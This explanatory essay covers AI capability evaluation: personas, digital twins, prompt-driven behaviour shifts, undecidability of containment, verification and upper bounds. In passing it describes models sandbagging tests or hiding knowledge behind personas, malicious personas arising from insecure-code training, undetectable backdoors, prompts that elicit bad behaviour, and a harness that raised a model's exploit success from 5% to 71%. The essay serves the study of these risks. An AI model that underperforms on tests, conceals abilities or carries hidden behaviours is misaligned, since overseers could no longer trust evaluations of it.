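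Code can't take over steps that require judgement, so on a long task made up of such steps, the model's error rate matters again, as does the chance that someone or something catches a mistake. The execution tests here all used models from 2025 or earlier, so the specific length limits they found are out of date. But Zhao and colleagues' tests of GPT-6 Astra on whole chains of problems showed that the difficulty hadn't disappeared by late 2026.

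An evaluator can find out which ability a system lacks by giving it the same problem in several forms. If the system fails when given only examples but succeeds when the prompt states the rule, it had trouble inferring the rule. If it still fails with the rule but succeeds once it can run code, it had trouble carrying out the steps. If it fails in every form, the evaluator has better reason to doubt that users will get it to do the task, at least with similar tools and effort.

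## How closely models imitate people and other agents

The argument against negative findings assumes that, for any agent that runs on a computer, some prompt makes a universal system behave as that agent would. In practice, people rarely give a model another agent's program to trace. They ask it to answer as a nurse or a chess master would, and it imitates that role using what it learned from text. An evaluator needs to know how good such imitations are, and whether a model that performs poorly in one role can do better in another.

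### Why a text predictor can write as many authors

A large collection of human text has many authors, who disagree. To predict how a document continues, a model has to infer from the opening what kind of author wrote it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia in which each article lists statements that its author believes. A third of its authors believe a set of statements A, another third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labels showing who wrote which.

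The best possible prediction is a weighted average over the types of author:

p(next statement | text) = Σ p(author | text) × p(next statement | author)

Suppose A and B are the same size and don't overlap. An A-type author is then twice as likely as a believer in everything to write any particular statement from A. After one such statement the odds are 2 to 1 that the author is A-type, and after five they are 32 to 1. A single statement from B rules out an A-type author.

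Nobody gave the network this formula, but a simple classifier that read the network's internal values at the fifth token could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. On our assumptions, a perfect reasoner who had seen five statements would do no better, because one in 16 authors who believe everything will, by chance, write five statements in a row from the same set. Andreas could also control what the network wrote. When he set its starting values to the average for A-type articles, it generated A-type statements 89% of the time.

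The network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, since one article it generates may contradict the next, but within an article it behaves much like a particular author. A model's *persona* is the character or author whose behaviour the model is producing.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, treat a chatbot as playing a character. Its hidden prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such a character would. They compare this to improvised theatre because the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. In a game of 20 questions, a person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot with nowhere to record an object only generates answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well.

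Shanahan and colleagues call the model and its sampling loop a *simulator*, and the characters *simulacra*. "Simulator" means only that repeated sampling produces text that develops as the character's text plausibly would. The term can mislead, because a model can continue a person's text without containing a working replica of that person.

Some evidence links personas to particular training documents. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimates which training documents most influenced a given output. In two of its examples, an early AI assistant had answered as though it were a dangerous AI. For a model with 52 billion weights, the documents estimated to have most influenced these answers were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI.

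### Whether one agent stands behind the personas

Shanahan and colleagues think there is nobody behind the characters a model plays. On their view, a user who provokes a chatbot into making threats has drawn out another character rather than the model's true self. They were writing mainly about base models, which have only learned to predict text. Companies then put these models through *post-training*, which rewards the answers they want.

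Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can also make it express a wish to harm people. A person who slips security flaws into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. The wider effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code.

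Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything, and they describe a range of views about what else may be going on. At one end, the model is a "shoggoth" (a fictional monster) that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals at all.

One of their experiments bears on this disagreement. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user would flip a coin, then ask a probability question if it landed heads or make a harmful request if it landed tails. The text broke off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, even though it was completing the user's words, not the Assistant's. Across many versions of the experiment, the base model typically put each result at about 50%.

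So post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. This is evidence against the strictest view, that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor. But it doesn't show that there is a hidden agent, because the Assistant's preferences may simply influence everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure which view is right.

A hidden agent matters most for capability testing if it might fail a test on purpose, a form of sandbagging that a later section covers. But a model can conceal knowledge even if no agent in it intends to. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that has learned two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. The developer trains it to be knowledgeable in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to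 Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob isn't lying, because he has no such knowledge. A tester who questioned only Bob would wrongly conclude that the system lacked the information.

### Whether predicting an agent takes its abilities

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that training a model to predict human text doesn't limit it to the abilities of the people who wrote the text, because predicting what someone writes can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person who wrote the line "8633, 89, 97" only had to multiply 89 by 97. A model that reads from left to right receives 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. With large primes, no known method could factor the product in any reasonable time.

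Similarly, a person makes an error without effort, but an observer needs detailed knowledge of that person to predict exactly which error they will make. If the observer then played the person on stage, she would reproduce the errors without being as error-prone as that person.

Readers of the post objected that it moves from a claim about the training task to a claim about the trained model, when a task can reward superhuman ability without producing it. They also objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the task is harder than being a human, because a task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done. Predicting the next word perfectly is far beyond anyone, while predicting it a little better than chance is easy. In reply, Yudkowsky affirmed a narrower reading, that the task keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. That claim is sound, and it is enough to undermine the common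 guess.

In many cases, a model can predict an agent's text moderately well with very little of the agent's ability. For example, it can predict that a surgeon's report will mention sutures without being able to plan an operation. A low prediction error on an expert's text is therefore weak evidence that the model has the expert's skill, unless the test concentrates on the words that take skill to predict, such as the factors in the list of primes. Predicting an agent can also be harder than imitating it. The contrary agent from an earlier section, which reads a forecast and does the opposite, is trivial to imitate, but no forecast it reads can be correct.

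*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that post-trained chat models predicted text consistently worse than their base models, even on the kinds of text they had been trained to imitate. Further training on prediction did not close the gap. The models are from 2024 or earlier, but the result suggests that a chat model may be a poor choice for imitating a wide range of people.

### Digital twins of real people

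Researchers have measured how well models imitate particular individuals. A *digital twin* is a model that answers questions in a person's place, based on a large amount of information about that person in its prompt. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of over 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. They then gave the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, to both the people and their twins and compared each pair's answers.

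The AI twins had a reported relative accuracy of 85%, meaning they matched people's survey answers 85% as often as people repeated their own answers when they took the survey again. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers and their twins match 68%, the relative accuracy is 68 ÷ 80, or 85%.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that the data from this study are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions and can't fully evaluate the result. They ran a larger test with a public dataset, whose participants had already answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and other topics. The prompt for each digital twin contained one person's answers, about 128,000 characters. In 19 new studies, 1,784 of the participants and their twins answered the same questions,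 on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. The team registered 164 outcomes in advance.

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the person's and the twin's answers, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
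|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy was 75%, compared with 63% for random answers and 73% for a prompt with no information about the person. The 500 answers gave no statistically significant improvement in accuracy over 14 demographic facts. They did raise the correlation, which measures whether the people who scored higher on a question also had twins who scored higher. But the correlation was only about 0.2, so the twins captured only a little of what makes one person's answers differ from another's.

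Park and colleagues found a much higher correlation, partly because they calculated it differently. They correlated the answers across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues correlated them across people for each question. If nearly everyone approves of honesty and disapproves of theft, a twin that always gives those typical answers will correlate well with any given person across the two questions, even though its answers don't distinguish one person from another.

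The twins were also too rational and relied on stereotypes. Their mean answer to a question differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate for estimating a population average as asking ten people.

A better prompt might still work despite these results. Perhaps 500 answers aren't enough to predict how someone will respond to a new question, in which case even a close friend who read them would struggle. Peng and colleagues also tested only one way of building twins, and others may work better. But their test shows that claiming "some prompt would produce this person's behaviour" is far from having a method for finding that prompt. Their prompts were as long as a short book, and most of the content made little difference.

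### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

Training can improve imitation more than prompting does. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues trained a Llama model on records of 160 psychology experiments, covering over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment. Its predictions also remained accurate after some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story.

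Critics have questioned whether accurate prediction means that Centaur behaves like a person. In the main tests, it predicts each choice after seeing the person's actual earlier choices. Suppose someone playing two slot machines stays with the same machine on 90% of turns. A program that always repeats the person's last choice will be right 90% of the time without modeling how people learn from wins and losses. If that program plays by itself, it will never change machines.

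Sabrina Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, confirmed that Centaur predicts people's choices well. But when they had it take part in experiments itself, responding to its own earlier choices, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed or altered the task instructions and found that Centaur could still often predict the choices people had made under the original instructions. This suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the sequence of choices, without using the task description as a person would.

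To learn how a system would act over a whole task, an evaluator should prefer the kind of test that Namazova and colleagues ran. A system may predict an expert's next step well when it sees all the expert's earlier steps, but still go wrong when it has to continue from its own steps.

### Imitating skill at chess

Chess lets researchers measure skill and imitation separately, because players have ratings and their moves are recorded. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020) trained a set of neural networks called Maia. Each network learned from games by players with roughly the same rating, from 1100 to 1900 across the set. The networks learn by predicting what people did, although they are not language models. Each was best at predicting the moves of players rated near those it was trained on, and got about half of those moves right.

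Matching half of a player's moves is impressive when a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, but it is still far from emulation. A single move can decide a game, so two players who agree on most moves may have quite different results.

A network that learns from weak players can also become stronger than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on chess games by players rated no higher than 1000. When they set it to pick its most probable move nearly every time, it played at about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95%, counting a draw as half a win.

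A model that imitates weak chess players can outplay them for the same reason that voting let MAKER complete a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi. Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, and no single mistake is made by more than 15%. A network that imitates these players faithfully will choose moves in the same proportions and be right 40% of the time. If the harness always takes the network's most probable move, it will be right every time. The method fails when most players make the same mistake, and it needs variety in the training games. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on games by players rated up to 1500, it did not clearly surpass those players.

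The most faithful imitation and the best play therefore come from different sampling settings. An evaluator who samples moves in proportion to the model's probabilities may report a rating of 1000 for a model that can play at 1500 with a different setting. The result also means that evaluators can't assume the best example in a system's training data is an upper limit on its ability.

### How a persona changes a test score

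An ordinary prompt can also change how often a model answers truthfully. TruthfulQA is a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong, because of an urban legend or a popular misunderstanding. According to Andreas, GPT-3-era models answered roughly 38% of the questions truthfully with a standard prompt. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought carefully about them, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained facts about the questions.

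A tester who had used only the conspiracy prompt might have reported that the model couldn't answer more than a fifth of the questions. That would have been wrong, because the same weights scored 58% with the Professor Smith prompt. Even 58% is only the best score from three prompts, and a fourth might have done better.

A system can do at least as well as its best score with any persona, but a weak score with one persona doesn't rule out a strong score with another. Shanahan and colleagues similarly write that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all its characters. How much the persona affects scores will differ between models. Post-trained assistants already play a knowledgeable character by default, so evaluators may now gain much less from prompting a model to play a professor.

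A persona also can't give a model ability that it lacks. Even as Professor Smith, the model got 42% of the questions wrong. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author who believes that water boils at 50°C and so passes the mistake on to a character. If that character is a scientist, they may still sound like an expert, and a reader who knows no science may not notice the mistake. Tests of expertise therefore have to check results, such as whether the code runs or the diagnosis is correct, because a grader who goes by tone may give wrong answers high scores.

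Imitations of weak characters can instead be too capable. The digital twins were more rational than the people they represented, so a model playing a beginner may do better than a real beginner. Its score then doesn't measure a real beginner's ability or the model's own.

A model that closely matches a person on sampled questions may still differ from them in rare cases. Suppose a certain kind of emergency comes up once in 10,000 decisions. A random sample of 500 decisions has only about a 5% chance of including at least one. The model and the person could agree on all 500 and still act completely differently in an emergency. An evaluator who cares about these emergencies has to include them in the test deliberately.

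### Which behaviours a prompt can bring out

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Yotam Wolf, Noam Wies and colleagues prove a theorem about how far prompts can shift a model from one kind of behaviour to another. They treat the model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, much like the mixture of authors in Andreas's encyclopedia. The theorem requires the bad component to have some weight above zero, however small. It also requires text from the two components to differ enough that each further sentence in the bad component's style shifts the odds towards that component by some minimum amount on average.

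Under these assumptions, a long enough prompt can make the bad behaviour as likely as it would be under the bad component alone. Suppose that component starts with odds of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds by ten. After six sentences the two components are equally likely, and after eight the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the bad one. Training that makes the bad component a thousand times rarer wouldn't put the behaviour out of reach, because the user would need only three more sentences to get the same odds.

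The theorem assumes that a model is a mixture of this kind, but doesn't establish that real models are. Work on personas makes the assumption plausible, but the coin experiment suggests that post-training can alter everything a model writes, not just how much weight each character gets. A harness can also limit the prompt's length or filter the output, so a prompt that works in theory may be useless in practice.

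For capability claims, the most important assumption is that some component already produces the behaviour. This is reasonable for rudeness, which is common in the training text, but much less obvious for a skill such as designing a new enzyme. If no component has the skill, shifting weight between components won't help, and the prompt would have to supply the method itself. Wolf and colleagues offer no test for whether a component with a given skill has a very low weight or doesn't exist.

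## What undecidability does and does not say about testing

Trying prompts one at a time can't settle whether some untried prompt would work. A checking program could instead read the weights and the harness's code to work out whether any prompt would get the system to do the task, but theorems from 1936 and 1951 show that no such program can succeed on every possible system. Several papers have concluded from this that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe, and the same reasoning seems to undermine any claim that a system can't do something.

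### The halting problem

A program that counts from 1 to 100 stops, but one that searches for a number that is both even and odd runs forever. The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will stop. Turing and Church showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose someone had written such a program, H. We could use it to write another program, C, which reads the text of a program and uses H to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. C then does the opposite, running forever if H predicts halting and halting if H predicts running forever. When we run C on its own text, H's prediction is about that very run, so the prediction is wrong either way. H therefore can't exist. The agent in an earlier section that reads a forecast and does the opposite works the same way.

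A yes-or-no problem is *undecidable* if no program finishes with the right answer in every case. For the halting problem, the difficulty is in confirming that a program never halts. We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but a program still running after a year might stop tomorrow.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that the same difficulty affects almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that depends only on what output a program gives for each input. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

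Take the property "never outputs the forbidden string F", where F might be the text of a working exploit. Suppose a program S could decide this for every program. To find out whether some program P halts on an input x, we write a new program, W, that does the following:

1. Ignore any input to W.
2. Run P on x without showing its output.
3. If P finishes, output F.

W outputs F if P halts on x, and otherwise outputs nothing. We could therefore determine whether P halts on x by running S on W. Since no program can solve the halting problem, S can't exist.

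The proof works for other properties with a small change. A program that never outputs anything either has the property or lacks it. We pick a program, Q, for which the opposite is true, and make W run Q on W's own input in step 3. W then behaves like Q if P halts and like the silent program if it doesn't, so deciding whether W has the property would again solve the halting problem.

"Some prompt gets this system to output a working exploit" is a property of this kind, but the number of lines in a program is not, because it depends on the program's text and can be found by counting.

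The theorem allows a checker whose definite answers are all correct, provided it sometimes answers "don't know". For example, it could clear programs that contain no output instruction, flag those that output F within an hour of running, and answer "don't know" for the rest.

### From programs to superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) applies these results to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. It describes a control program that reads the AI's program and a description of the state of the world, determines whether running the AI would harm humans, and blocks it if so. The proof follows the one above, with "harm humans" in place of "output F". A program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and then performs a harmful action does harm only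 if the machine halts, so no control program can judge every case correctly.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory" assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, and concludes that containing it is impossible. The paper also infers from Rice's theorem that we may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived, which comes close to saying that capability evaluations can't work.

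*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) similarly uses the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. An evaluator can accept this, because they can run a system and observe what it does without having to predict it.

Alfonseca and colleagues set a very high standard for containment. Their control program must block the AI whenever it would do harm and allow it to act in every other case. A cautious program that blocked every action it couldn't confirm was harmless would fail this standard, even if it prevented all harm. It might also block so much that the AI became useless, but the theorem doesn't establish how much it would block.

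The larger problem is that the proof doesn't rule out determining whether a particular AI is harmful. It shows only that no control program works for every AI program in every situation.

### All programs and a single program

Reading a program that consists of the single instruction "print hello" is enough to prove that it never outputs F. Rice's theorem allows this, because it rules out only a single method that works for all programs. For any one program, either a checker that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. We may not know which, but Rice's theorem doesn't show that we can't find out.

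Some facts about individual programs can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in those axioms and output F if it found one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never outputs F, but by Gödel's theorem this can't be proved from the axioms. Logicians design such examples to be unprovable, and we have no particular reason to think that whether a chatbot can write an exploit is a question of this kind.

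Alfonseca and colleagues use *busy beavers* to illustrate how hard undecidable problems are. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most marks of any machine with the same number of states that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. No program can identify the busy beavers for every number of states. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the five-state record was 4,098 marks after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had settled whether about 40 other five-state machines ever halt.

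In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine runs for longer than the record holder before halting. The general problem remains undecidable, and the six-state case looks far harder, since a six-state machine found in 2010 runs for over 10^36,534 steps before halting. But people solved trillions of individual cases of an undecidable problem by finding arguments that each covered a large group of machines, and by studying the hardest machines separately.

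Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also stresses the difference between every program and a particular one. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that developers decide what to build, so they don't have to control a machine that arrived from outer space. Fox accepts this but worries that modern neural networks are so hard to understand that they might as well have come from there. Their opacity is a good reason to expect proofs about them to be difficult, but it is unrelated to Rice's theorem.

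### Properties that include a time limit

Fox mainly objects that Rice's theorem covers fewer properties than Alfonseca and colleagues assume. The theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's outputs alone, so two programs that always give the same outputs must either both have such a property or both lack it. Fox argues that intelligence probably isn't such a property, because it depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, we might not have called it intelligent, however good its answers were. Adding pointless loops slows a program without changing its outputs, so a property that requires speed doesn't depend on outputs alone.

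This shows only that Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly. The theorem also doesn't cover the property "has an even number of lines and never outputs F", but that property is still undecidable, because we can add a blank line to W when necessary and repeat the proof. Fox accepts that a property outside the theorem may be undecidable for other reasons, and that containment is undecidable if it depends only on outputs. He would define containment more broadly, so that a machine that writes a secret on its tape and erases it before answering doesn't count as contained. This extra requirement seems unlikely to make the outputs easier to check.

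His distinction is more helpful for capability claims, because they usually include a resource limit. "This system can write a working exploit" is a claim about outputs alone, but adding "within ten million steps" makes it also a claim about how much work the system does. The limit makes the claim decidable, provided we have a precise test for a working exploit. A program can read only a limited amount of input in ten million steps, so a checker has a finite number of runs to go through. The checker can also handle the program W by running it for ten million steps and seeing whether F has appeared.

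### Systems built to stop

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), revised as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose a way to build AI that avoids the undecidability problem. They assume a *judge*, a program that takes an AI's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Rice's theorem rules out a method for determining whether an arbitrary AI will always satisfy the judge. But a developer can start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way.

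In the simplest example, the judge checks each output before the system releases it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default. The system also has to halt, since the judge can't check an output that never arrives. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, but an agent that keeps working until it produces a stop signal may never stop. The harness can fix this with a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps.

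Melo and colleagues state that if a system is guaranteed to halt, its other properties become decidable too. This also requires a limit on the length of the input. Suppose we change W so that it receives a number n, runs P on x for n steps, and outputs F if P has finished by then or "OK" if it hasn't. The new program halts on every input, but to know whether any n makes it output F, we would still have to know whether P ever halts on x. If n can't exceed a million, we can try every value. Their main example, a neural network with inputs of fixed size, meets this condition.

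The filter is only as accurate as its judge. Ordinary code can detect a particular string, but recognising every text that would help someone attack a computer may take as much skill as carrying out the attack. Melo and colleagues also warn that if the judge checks one output at a time, its guarantee doesn't automatically extend to an agent that uses the model in a loop. The agent might write a harmful program in 50 harmless-looking pieces. The filter also limits only what the whole system releases, so if someone obtains the weights and runs them without it, a proof about the filtered system is no evidence of what the unfiltered model can do.

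### Running every input

A system with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so questions about its behavior are decidable in principle. A deterministic computer with eight states that is still running after eight steps must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same sequence forever. The same argument applies to a computer with billions of bits of memory. If the system also has a time limit, an evaluator could run it on every input it can read and see whether F ever appears. If the system picks tokens at random, the evaluator could go through every possible continuation and calculate the exact probability of F.

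The obstacle is the number of inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens and 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens (a page or two of text).

If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a computer that had tested 10^18 prompts a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than 10^116 prompts. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2^80, or 10^24, as a tractable size for such a check. If the system can browse the web, its inputs also include the text of every page it might open.

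Since the difficulty is the number of prompts, an evaluator can look for ways to handle many of them at once. For example, if the harness deletes everything after the first 20 tokens, all prompts with the same first 20 tokens lead to the same result. That still leaves 10^100 cases, but a proof can sometimes cover an enormous or infinite number of inputs with a few calculations.

### What verification can prove

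*Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise specification on every permitted input. Alfonseca and colleagues mention its use in train scheduling, but argue that it can't work for a superintelligence because it applies only to very restricted programs and inputs. A trained network with fixed weights and a bounded input is restricted in this way, although it may be very large.

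Many verifiers calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a small network takes two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and computes

a = max(0, x − y)
b = max(0, y − x)
output = a + b

Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and the output is at most 2. This short calculation covers infinitely many inputs. But the true maximum is 1. The calculation gives a higher bound because it includes the case where a and b are both 1, which can't happen.

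We can find the exact limit by considering two cases. If x is at least as large as y, then b is 0 and the output is x − y. If y is larger, then a is 0 and the output is y − x. Both differences are at most 1, so the network never outputs more than 1.

Each additional unit of this type can double the number of cases, so 300 units may produce 2^300, or about 10^90, although a good verifier can discard most of them early by calculating ranges. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that checking networks of this type is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They still verified properties of drone collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units. One property was that a network wouldn't advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. Researchers have since verified much larger networks, often to show that small changes to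 an image can't change the label a network gives it.

A frontier language model is much harder to verify. It has far more units, and it takes its own output as input, so a verifier has to follow every token the model might write through all the later passes. The evaluator also needs a precise specification, such as "never advises 'clear of conflict' for these positions and speeds", and nobody has a complete mathematical definition of text that would help an attacker.

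Proofs about the harness are more realistic, because it is ordinary software. A developer might prove that the harness always stops the model after a million tokens, or that it passes on only commands from an approved list. Such a proof can support a firm limit on what the system does, as long as users can't change the harness.

### Updates and untested inputs

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that an exhaustive search could settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. He argues that this isn't enough, because a guarantee would have to cover every finite configuration of hardware the AI might run on. He then applies Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can decide, for every statement in a basic logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. But an evaluator normally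 needs to know about one system on known hardware, and a proof about that system doesn't have to cover every statement or every structure.

His argument about systems that rewrite themselves is more relevant to testing. He considers the property "if this system is safe now, it will still be safe after its next modification". He shows that, under some conditions on how the modification works, Rice's theorem applies to this property too, so no program can decide it in advance for every system. By similar reasoning, an evaluator has no general method for predicting whether a model that can't do a task now will still be unable to do it after its next update.

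The evaluator can still test the new version when it arrives. Gumbau Mezquita replies that testing takes time, and the new version may already be acting during the test. He acknowledges that the developer can avoid this by keeping the system switched off until the test is finished, but he counts that as a sacrifice. It would delay releases for a company that puts out a new model every few months, and it could make a system that rewrites itself every minute useless.

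He also proves that for any finite set of test inputs, there is a program that behaves well on all of them and badly on every other input. The program only has to contain a list of the tests. In a capability evaluation, the equivalent would be a system that fails on every prompt the testers try and succeeds on all the rest.

Testing a system on some inputs can't prove how it will behave on the rest, but this is equally true of pocket calculators. A calculator could get every sum right that anyone has ever checked and every other sum wrong. We don't worry about this, because we know roughly how calculators work and nobody has a reason to build one like that. An AI system is also unlikely to acquire a weakness on exactly the testers' prompts if those prompts played no part in its training. The risk is greater if someone wants to hide an ability. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning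 Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can hide behaviour that no feasible amount of testing would reveal.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no AI can be both fully general and permanently certifiable as safe, but he agrees that whether a particular system ever misbehaves outside its tests is an empirical question. To answer it, evaluators need evidence about how that system was made and how the untested inputs compare with the tested ones.

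## What a test result shows, and when it can serve as an upper limit

If a system writes a working exploit during a test, testers know it can write one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a result a *lower bound* on the system's capabilities, because the system can do at least this much. An *upper bound* is a claim that a system can do no more than a certain amount under stated conditions. A developer needs an upper bound to justify guarding a system less closely because of something it can't do.

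Successes need checking too. The system may have guessed, exploited a bug in the scoring program, or remembered a published solution from its training text. Once testers have ruled these out, a success shows that the system can do the task, even if it fails later, but the success may be a poor guide to other tasks. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a system that gets 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions right will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set. But attackers don't pick problems from a standard set, and the system may do better or worse in real conditions.

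Failures have many more possible explanations than successes. The harness may have cut off half the instructions, or the web browser may not have loaded a page properly. The model may have refused on ethical grounds, done half the job and suggested that the user finish it, or run out of tokens. A bug fix, a bigger token budget or a little extra training would often solve these problems, so such failures are hardly evidence that the model lacks the skill. The evidence is stronger if the model keeps making the same reasoning error after the testers have tried several ways to help.

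A system can also fail before it reaches the part of the test that matters. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated network that focuses on attacks against the computers that control industrial equipment, known as operational technology. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network and didn't complete the test, so AISI did not conclude that it is bad at attacking industrial systems.

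### The case against upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart argue that current kinds of evaluation, however thorough, can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities. Testers have no principled way to know whether a model could have done better, and a new harness or extra training may let it succeed at tasks it failed.

Their main example is the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw that lets an attacker write past the end of a program's allotted memory. Project Naptime later put the same model in a different harness, where it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Treating 5% as the model's limit would therefore have understated its ability by a factor of 20.

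This is a better argument than the one from universality because it relies on improvements people have found, rather than on prompts that must exist somewhere. It shows that a single failed test can be badly misleading, but not that every failure is, or that testers can't learn to tell which ones are.

Testers can forecast how well a model might do a task with more effort, even though they can't guarantee that no future technique will get it to succeed. They could spend a million dollars trying to improve the model's performance, record how its score rose with their effort, and forecast the score for ten or a hundred times as much effort. The developer could agree beforehand to add safeguards if the top of the forecast's 95% range crossed a danger threshold. Comparing such forecasts with later results would show how far off they tend to be.

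We don't yet know whether scores rise with effort regularly enough to be forecast. A forecast based on a smooth trend would miss a jump from 5% to 71%. If forecasts proved unreliable, developers would at least learn that they need wide safety margins.

Even without a forecast, we can say how much a failure should change our minds. Let P be the probability, before the test, that the system has the ability, and let m be the chance that the testers miss an ability that is there. If a system without the ability never passes, then after a failure

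P(able, given failure) = P × m / (P × m + 1 − P)

Suppose P, the probability before the test that the model has the ability, is 50%. If the testers would miss the ability one time in ten, a failed test lowers that probability to about 9%. If they would miss it eight times in ten, the probability falls only to about 44%. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability when the testers are better at drawing abilities out.

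### Standing in for the user and for the model

*Elicitation* is the effort to get a model's best performance on a task through prompting, tools or further training. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what must be true for elicitation to support an upper bound. It defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound on particular models' scores on a measure of risk in a particular deployment. Such an evaluation typically takes four steps.

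1. Choose a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into a company's code each month.
2. Build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it.
3. Use elicitation to find the most that the model could achieve on the proxy task.
4. Extrapolate from the proxy task to the original measure of risk.

A low score on the proxy task is therefore only part of the argument. The testers must also defend the third and fourth steps, and the third involves two problems.

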